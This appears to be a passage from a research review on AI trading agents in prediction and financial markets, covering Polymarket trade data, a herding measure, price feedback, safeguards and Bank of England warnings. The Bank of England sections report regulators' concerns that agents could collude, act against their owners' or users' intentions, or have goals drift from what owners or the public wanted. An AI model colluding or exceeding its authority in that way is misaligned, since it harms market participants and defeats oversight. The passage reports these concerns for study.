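Polymarket is the best place to look for agents because it records every completed trade on a public blockchain. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) uses 255 million trades from the 28 days to 27 March 2026, with the account on each side and the party that initiated the trade. Researchers need this full record because they can't reliably infer from Polymarket's live price feed whether the buyer or the seller initiated a trade. When Dubach tried, the results were right only about 59% of the time, little better than chance. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) uses a larger set of 588 million trades by 2.48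 million accounts, going back to November 2022.

Polymarket calls these accounts wallets. A person may own several wallets or share one with others. Researchers can't tell from a wallet's address whether a person or a program controls it, so they have to infer this from behaviour.

The simplest clue that a wallet is automated is how often it trades. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) followed 971 wallets, chosen mainly for their high past profits, which bought or sold 3.38 million times between 6 and 13 October 2026. That averages about 3,500 times each, or once every three minutes, day and night. At least some of these wallets must be automated, although the study doesn't label them as bots and a few very busy ones may account for much of the average. But speed mainly identifies arbitrage and market-making programs. A search for fast wallets would have missed all six agents in Prediction Arena,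 which made between two and about 16 trades a day on Kalshi.

Another clue is how the order arrived. *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (2026) examined Pump.fun, a market for new cryptocurrency tokens, and classified trades as bot-like if they bypassed the site's graphical interface. This method could catch slow agents, but it would group all three kinds of program together and miss an agent that clicks through the website as a person does.

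Even with a perfect classification, the share of bots would depend on whether one counts traders or money. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* found that the top 1% of Polymarket wallets accounted for 79.2% of financial participation. If all of those wallets were automated and no others were, bots would make up 1% of the traders and 79% of the money. A claim about "the share of bots" therefore means little unless it specifies both the unit and the kind of program.

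None of these records gives a usable estimate of how much opinion-forming agents trade, and industry forecasts don't provide one. In *Who's trading your crypto?*, Ang (2026) quotes the head of Nansen, a blockchain analytics company, who expects trading through agents to be the norm by 2028. This prediction comes from someone with a commercial interest in the subject and doesn't measure current trading.

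### A measure of herding

If researchers could identify agents' accounts, they could test whether the agents tend to trade on the same side. The economists Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny devised a standard measure for this in a study of pension funds. For one contract in one period, it is

H = |B/N − p| − A.

N is the number of agents that traded the contract, B is the number that bought Yes (buying No counts as selling Yes), and p is the average share of Yes buyers across all contracts in that period. A is the expected value of |B/N − p| if each agent bought Yes independently with probability p.

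Suppose ten agents trade a contract within an hour, eight buy Yes, and p is 0.5. The first term is 0.3. If each agent chose a side by tossing a coin, the share of Yes buyers would differ from one half by 0.123 on average, so H is 0.177. One such result could easily be luck, but an average H well above zero over hundreds of contracts would show that the agents tend to choose the same side.

The measure has to cover only the agents, because every trade has both a buyer and a seller. Eight agents can all buy Yes only if other traders sell it to them.

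It also misses a bias that affects every contract equally. In the study of daily stock recommendations described earlier, three models giving Buy or Sell advice almost always all recommended Buy in calm markets. If agents traded that way, p would be close to 1, each stock's share of buyers would be close to p, and H would be near zero. Researchers should therefore report p alongside H.

Ren and colleagues found no study in their survey that applied this or any similar measure to live trading by agents. The main obstacle is a lack of labels identifying the agents. Polymarket's records give the time and direction of each trade, but a researcher would also need to know which wallets belong to agents, which wallets share an owner and which model each agent uses. Robinhood can identify agents' trades because they come from dedicated accounts, but customers can connect agents from any source. Zhang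 and colleagues have almost all the data needed for their six agents, including the side each took in every trade, its searches and its explanations for its decisions. If all six bought the same side of a contract and p was 0.5, H would be 0.34. Zhang and colleagues could average H over 57 days of trading.

### Why herding is not proof of feedback

A high value of H would show that agents trade alike, but not why. Suppose a weather service revises its forecast, and within an hour ten agents buy a contract and raise its price from 30 to 45 cents. All ten may have read the forecast, or one may have read it and the other nine may have bought because they saw the price rise. H is the same in both cases, although only the second involves feedback through beliefs. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would need to know what each agent had read before it traded, including which prices.

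Even with complete logs, we could not tell what the price would have been without the agents. Other traders would have seen the forecast too and might have raised the price to 45 cents a few minutes later. In that case, the agents made the price react sooner and did no harm. Random pushes like those on Manifold avoid this problem.

Researchers could partly test whether agreement among agents pushes prices too far by comparing prices with outcomes. They could collect all the cases in which at least eight of ten agents chose the same side, and record that side's price afterwards. If the price averaged 70 cents and the side won 70% of the time, the agents' agreement had not pushed prices too far on average. If the side won only 60% of the time, the agents had overshot, either because they followed each other or because they shared a mistake. Like any comparison with outcomes, this test can miss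 feedback in which prices influence the events themselves.

If trading firms priced AI agents' share orders separately from other customers' orders, the difference could also show whether the firms think agents' orders contain information. These firms pay brokers for the chance to fill customers' orders, and they profit most from orders that don't signal a wider price move. The Information, a technology news site, suggests that Robinhood may receive lower payments for agents' orders if agents act on news faster than people do. The payments could instead be higher if the agents' strategies are easy to anticipate.

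### Are autonomous traders still far off?

Many professionals doubt that agents will soon trade on their own in institutional markets. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (November 2026) reports that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise readers to take claims of AI adoption "with a pinch of salt" because adoption has no clear definition and there is no good way to measure the return on the money spent.

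*AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that nearly half of surveyed firms have generative AI in production. That could include tools that summarise documents and never place an order, so the figure doesn't show how many firms use AI agents to trade.

Technical evidence partly supports the sceptics. A firm must be able to explain its trades afterwards, which is difficult if the same inputs can lead to different decisions. Ren and colleagues describe a study that reran agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times across three finance tasks. Frontier models were consistent in 50% to 96% of cases. Smaller models were almost perfectly consistent but right only 20% to 42% of the time. US supervisors' guidance on model risk, issued in April 2026, does not cover AI agents, so banks have no settled standard to meet.

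The traders' forecast is weaker evidence than these obstacles, because their own jobs are at stake and models are improving quickly. The forecast is also about institutions, while Robinhood and Public have opened their services to individual investors. A few hundred dollars can move the price in a small prediction market, so agents could affect prices there long before a bank trusts them to manage a bond portfolio.

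AI agents can create feedback even when a person must approve their trades. Robinhood's in-app agents ask the customer to approve each trade unless the customer turns that setting off. If a thousand customers approve the same suggestion, their purchases move the price as much as a thousand autonomous purchases would, but more slowly. Approval reduces the shared error only to the extent that customers refuse trades.

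## Safeguards: which changes to agents or markets reduce the problem

Possible safeguards include asking a person to approve each trade and changing how an agent forms its forecast, how it earns money, how the market handles orders, or what supervisors can see. Researchers have tested only a few of these on language-model agents, and apparently none in a live market where agents could move a price and then read it again.

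| Safeguard | Evidence from language-model agents |
|---|---|
| Forecasting first, then combining with the price | Tested for accuracy, but not in markets the agents could move |
| Mixing models or roles | Tested in simulated markets: less correlated errors, no clear gain in accuracy |
| Tracing reports to their origin | Proposed only |
| Paying for added information | Agents have traded under the LMSR, but without a comparison of reward schemes |
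| Halts, price bands and auctions | Proposed only, though exchanges use them for people and older programs |
| Varying risk rules and slowing trades | Simulated, but with simple rule-following programs |
| Disclosing the model behind an account | Proposed only |

### Forecasting before seeing the price

An agent can research a question without looking at the market, record its forecast, and then combine it with the price using a weight fixed in advance. With equal weights, a forecast of 70% and a price of 50 cents give a combined forecast of 60%. The developer can see from the record whether the agent had a view of its own, and can later check the weight against outcomes.

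Averaging also prevents the simplest kind of double counting. In the first worked example, an agent raised the price to 0.667, read a blog that quoted 67%, and doubled its odds again. If it had averaged its recorded forecast of 67% with the quoted figure, its forecast would have stayed at 67%, and it would have had no reason to buy more.

In active markets, Alur and colleagues' combination of an AI forecast and the price was more accurate than either alone. But a fixed weight suits only the average market, and the agent misses what it could have learned by investigating the price. Suppose an agent forecasts 60% for a candidate whose contract costs 3 cents. It has probably missed something, perhaps that the candidate withdrew that morning. A sensible rule would let the agent search again, as long as it keeps both forecasts and labels the second as made after seeing the price.

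A less obvious problem is that repeating the procedure cancels the weight the agent gives the market. With a forecast of 70%, a price of 0.50 and equal weights, the agent buys until the price is 0.60. In the next cycle it averages 70% with the new price, gets 65%, and buys until the price is 0.65. The cycle after that takes the price to 0.675. With further cycles, the price approaches 0.70, the agent's own forecast.

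In an LMSR market with b at 100, the agent can fix this exactly. Its first purchase was 40.5 shares, which raised the log odds by 0.405. If it subtracts that amount from the log odds of the current price before averaging, it recovers the original price of 0.50, gets 60% again, and stops. It can't do the same for other agents' purchases. If ten copies of the model trade one after another, each with the same forecast and the same weight of one half, the price passes 0.68 by the fourth copy and ends at almost 0.70. To correct for this, each copy would need to know which earlier trades came from the other nine.

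### Tracing reports to their origin

An agent that traces its sources would note where each article got its information and when, then count each origin once. Suppose it finds six articles that favour Yes. Four repeat one news agency's report, one quotes the market's odds, and one describes a new court filing. If the agent starts from even odds and doubles them for each article, it reaches 64 to 1, or 98%. Doubling them only for the agency report and the filing gives 4 to 1, or 80%.

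The article about the odds adds nothing if the agent has already taken the price into account. If the agency report came out yesterday and the contract has traded heavily since, the price probably already reflects the report, and only the filing might be new.

Nobody seems to have measured how well language models do this or whether it improves their trading. The only indirect evidence is Murphy's finding that an agent did best when it heavily discounted its search results, but poor judgement by the model could also explain that result.

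Tracing reports to their origin can also discard real information. If two newspapers report the same leak after each has confirmed it with its own contacts, the second report deserves some weight. An article about a jump in the odds may explain why they jumped. A true scoop from an unnamed source looks much like the false tariff headline of 2025, so an agent that waits for a known origin will be late to some real news. The checks also cost money, which matters in small markets where correcting a price earns a few cents.

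### Paying for what a forecast adds

In the experiment by Hommes and colleagues, forecasters earned points for predicting a price determined by everyone's forecasts, so they benefited from agreeing with one another. The logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) instead rewards traders for improving the market's forecast. A trader who moves the price of Yes from p to q and holds the shares until settlement earns b × ln(q/p) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, where b sets the market's liquidity. If q equals p, both amounts are zero, so a trader earns nothing by agreeing with the market.

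This protection is incomplete. The LMSR scores each trade only against the price just before it, so an agent that confirms an earlier trader's report earns nothing. Traders can still profit by selling to trend followers before settlement or by causing the event they bet on.

Numerai, a hedge fund that buys stock forecasts from outside data scientists, compares each model with the crowd. It combines the submitted forecasts, weighted by the money their owners have staked on them, into what it calls the Meta Model. One of its scores, Meta Model Contribution, removes the part of a forecast that the Meta Model could already have supplied and measures how well the rest matches later returns. With all forecasts on the same scale, the score is roughly

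contribution = r(forecast, returns) − r(forecast, Meta Model) × r(Meta Model, returns),

where r is a correlation. Suppose the Meta Model's correlation with returns is 0.03, which is small but can be valuable across thousands of shares.

| Model | Correlation with returns | Correlation with the Meta Model | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Near copy | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.0015 |
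| Independent but weaker | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| Random guesses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weaker model contributes about nine times as much as the near copy, although it is less accurate. Being different isn't enough, because random guessing earns nothing on average.

The scores this method produces are noisy. With 5,000 stocks whose returns were independent, luck alone would typically move a score by about 0.014 in one round, as much as the weaker model's whole contribution. A prediction market has one outcome per contract, so a platform would need results from many contracts before it could tell a useful dissenter from a lucky one. This would take a very long time with long-dated contracts.

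### Halts, price bands and auctions

A halt stops trading for a set time, as in the five-second pause of 2010. A price band rejects trades too far from a recent price. A periodic auction collects orders over an interval and matches them at one price. All three give traders time to check what is happening and new buyers or sellers time to arrive.

The five agents that double-counted one news item took the price from 0.50 to 0.97 by trading one after another. In a single auction, all five would start from 0.50 and conclude that the contract was worth 0.667, so none would pay more and the price couldn't go higher. But if they misread the new price in the same way before each later auction, it would reach 0.80 in the second and 0.97 in the fifth. With hourly auctions, the error would take hours to build up instead of minutes, which helps only if someone uses the time to work out how much of the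 news the price already reflects.

None of these devices corrects a belief that traders share. After a halt, agents that have read the same false report will place the same orders again. Errors that build slowly may never trigger a safeguard. A 10-point band would have allowed all of Rasooly and Rozzi's 5-point pushes, most of which still affected the price a month later.

Prices in prediction markets also jump for legitimate reasons more often than share prices do. A court ruling can move the right price of a contract from 0.30 to 0.97 at once. If the platform allowed a move of only 10 points every five minutes, the price would take half an hour to reach 0.97, and anyone who read it before then would be misled. Auctions delay learning too. In Galanis's markets, each agent had to see the previous agent's trade to infer that agent's signal, and nobody could see earlier trades in a single auction.

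Rules aimed at a particular weakness can work much better. When Polymarket began settling its five-minute Bitcoin contract on an average price, most of the manipulation stopped. This remedy only works for contracts that settle on a market price.

### Automated wealth managers that sell together

Kohli made the most detailed comparison of safeguards, using a simulated market in the shares of 20 large US companies, with daily returns drawn in blocks from 33 years of real data. The agents are automated advisers that follow simple rules, not language models. They manage the portfolios of many clients and, in the main version, hold 5% of the market. The price impact of their net orders grows with the square root of the unfilled imbalance and is larger when the market is volatile.

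Each adviser's view of a stock has a part common to all AI models, a part specific to its provider and a part specific to the client. Kohli took the providers' market shares from chatbot usage in September 2026, when one company had 80.5% of it. At that concentration, the clients' views are equivalent to about 2.0 independent views, however many clients there are. If many providers had equal market shares, the number would rise only to 3.5.

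A separate program checks each client's risk every day. For half the clients, it limits volatility, the size of a portfolio's typical price swings. A client who normally keeps 60% in shares has a limit of 12% a year, so if estimated volatility rises to 16%, the program cuts the holding to 45%. A client who keeps 90% in shares has a limit of 18%. A portfolio's volatility is roughly the fraction held in shares times the market's volatility, so the cautious client and the bold one both start selling when market volatility passes 20%. For 30% of clients, another rule halves the holding after a 15% loss. These sales lower prices and raise measured volatility, which can set off more sales. Clients also consult their advisers more after large market moves, which adds to the trading.

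When the advisers held 1% of the market, Kohli found that their own trading caused falls of more than 0.62% in 1% of five-day periods. That threshold rose to 1.41% when they held 5% of the market and 2.16% when they held 15%. It was about one and a half to two times as high as with traditional automated advisers that had identical views but reviewed each client once a month. Ordinary volatility barely changed, so someone monitoring only volatility would have missed the danger.

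The table shows each safeguard's effect on this tail loss, with 95% margins of error, and on clients' risk-adjusted yearly return.

| Change | Tail loss | Clients' return, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% ± 5 | +0.03 |
| Views mostly specific to each client | +6% ± 3 | +0.41 |
| Strong random noise in each view | +12% ± 4 | −2.26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% ± 6 | +0.40 |
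| Cap on advisers' total trading | −35% ± 4 | 0.00 |
| Different settings for risk rules | −52% ± 6 | −0.02 |
| The last three together | −63% ± 4 | +0.36 |

More varied views did not help because views mostly move money between shares. An adviser that prefers one company's shares sells others to buy them, so even a mistake shared by every client produces little net selling of the whole market. The risk rules, by contrast, make everyone sell everything at once. The cap, which limits the advisers' trading once it passes a fifth of normal daily volume, applied on 14.6% of days when used alone and 0.7% when combined with the other two changes.

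Kohli repeated the test of the combined changes under 14 other sets of assumptions, and the reduction was always between 59% and 70%. The benefit to clients varied much more, so it is safer to conclude that the changes cost clients little than that they make them richer. In a replay of the 2020 crash with advisers holding 10% of the market, the advisers' trading deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points, and the combined changes reduced that to 2.5 points.

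Varying the settings has a large benefit partly because Kohli gave every client a limit that corresponds to the same market volatility. Real firms may already differ more than that, which would reduce the benefit. The model also has no arbitrageurs who could buy when the advisers sell. But the mechanism does occur in real markets. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) notes that automatic rebalancing by leveraged funds recently amplified falls in South Korean shares.

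### Why a prediction market may be different

In a market on a single event, a shared mistake doesn't cancel out. If every agent wrongly thinks Yes is too cheap, they all buy the same contract and distort the price that other people read. A prediction market is more like a single share in Kohli's model than like the index.

Advisers' views did affect price distortions in single shares. When advisers acted on their views more boldly, the largest distortions grew from 3.9% to 4.9%. With these bolder advisers, making views more specific to each client reduced the distortions by 9%, give or take 7, and using ten equal providers by only 3%, give or take 5. If this carries over to prediction markets, agents with different information would help more than agents with different models, since models from different companies tend to interpret the same evidence in the same way.

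Spreading clients across several providers reduced the damage when one provider failed. Kohli fed false pessimistic news to a single provider for five days. The market fell 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients and 0.19% when it was one of ten equal-sized providers. When every provider received the false news, the market fell about 1.2% or 1.3%, however clients were divided.

The lesson about synchronised rules applies most directly to feedback through events. Suppose a hundred companies tell their cash-management agents to withdraw deposits when the odds of a bank failure pass 20%. A rise from 19% to 21% would trigger all of them. If their thresholds were spread evenly between 15% and 25%, the same rise would trigger about twenty. The drawback is that some companies would act on weaker evidence than they would like, and others later than they would like.

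### What the Bank of England has said

Central banks worry mainly about shares, bonds and bank deposits, but the proposals they discuss would affect the same kinds of agent. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. She warned that agents responding in the same way to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their goals had drifted from what their owners or the public wanted.

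Breeden raised three possible remedies as questions for research: making markets more resilient, writing public-policy aims into agents' objectives, and adding circuit breakers or "kill switches" that could limit or stop trading across a market if faulty models caused a collapse. The second is the hardest to picture in practice, because an agent told to avoid destabilising a market might refuse to sell an overpriced contract, which would keep the price too high. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a human to check every action. The Bank is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations, called Project Logos, to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

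Warnings about AI trading agents became more frequent in November. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, gave a speech titled *Principals and Agents* on 11 November. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall as saying that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

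The discussion of AI agents in the Bank of England's record of the Committee's 19 November meeting is mostly about agents that act against their developers' or users' intentions. The Committee called for access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing, including by outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. It judged that the UK's rules for critical outside suppliers would only partly address the risks from frontier AI. From March 2027, financial firms must report more about the suppliers they depend on, so supervisors should be able to see where many firms rely on the same one.

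Controls of that kind would stop an agent from exceeding its authority, but agents can herd without misbehaving. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Committee's November assessment also said widespread automation could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if every agent worked as intended. The Committee considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions still limited. In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of respondents to the full questionnaire had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

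Supervisors would also need a way to measure the risk, and Kohli proposes an index based on the volatility of agents' combined orders, the volatility of the market and an estimate of price impact. Calculated from the first half of each simulated history, the index explained 56% of the variation in later tail losses, whereas the concentration of providers explained none. The simulated markets were built on the same theory as the index, so real markets may be harder to forecast. Platforms could add up their clients' orders and report only the totals, with a little random noise to protect privacy.

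### Disclosing the model behind an account

Begin and colleagues suggest that prediction-market platforms monitor the effective number of forecasters and consider disclosing which model an account uses. They tested neither idea. Business Quarter describes a related need in banking, where firms will have to establish which system started a transaction, for whom and with what authority.

Labelling trades with the model that made them would help with two problems that agents can't solve alone. Someone who sees ten accounts buy Yes could tell whether they are ten copies of one model or ten different forecasters. Ten copies that pushed the price to 0.70 could also recognise each other's trades and stop treating that price as the opinion of other forecasters.

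Labels would be easy to misread, though. A reader who counts only the first account on each model would throw away any extra information the others have, and would miss the overlap between accounts on different models that may have read the same article. A platform could do better by estimating error correlations from settled contracts, but it would have to redo the estimates whenever owners switched to a new model.

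Owners may also give false labels, since a platform that sees only incoming orders can't tell which model produced them. If the labels are accurate, anyone could run the same model privately, learn how it reacts to a headline, and trade ahead of every account that uses it. Publishing each model's share of trading in a contract, instead of labelling individual accounts, would reduce that risk and still warn readers when one model was behind most of the trading.
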